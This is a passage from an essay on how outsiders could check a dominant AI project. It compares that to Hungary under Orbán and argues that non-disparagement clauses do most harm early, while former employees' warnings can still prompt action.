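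A newspaper could still publish whatever it learned. In Hungary, independent outlets did so throughout Orbán's time in office, and for years the government could safely ignore them. If a government ran or took over the dominant AI project, secrecy laws could replace the contracts, and anyone who revealed protected information might go to prison. The objection that a company cannot jail anyone would then no longer apply.

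Hungary also gives some reason for hope. Orbán's party controlled most of the media and had changed the election laws, and it still lost heavily. But the election took place on a fixed date, and he could not prevent people from voting against him. People outside an AI company have no scheduled vote to remove its leaders. Those who want a check on a dominant project would have to create one before it became dominant, while the company still needed their money, work or permission.

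Once an AI project had enough power to disregard its critics, a non-disparagement clause might hardly matter. The clause would do more harm earlier, when a former employee's warning could still lead a legislator or a competitor to act. It would also be easiest to remove then. Google, for example, would have less reason to keep its promise not to enforce its old clause if it no longer had to compete for staff.
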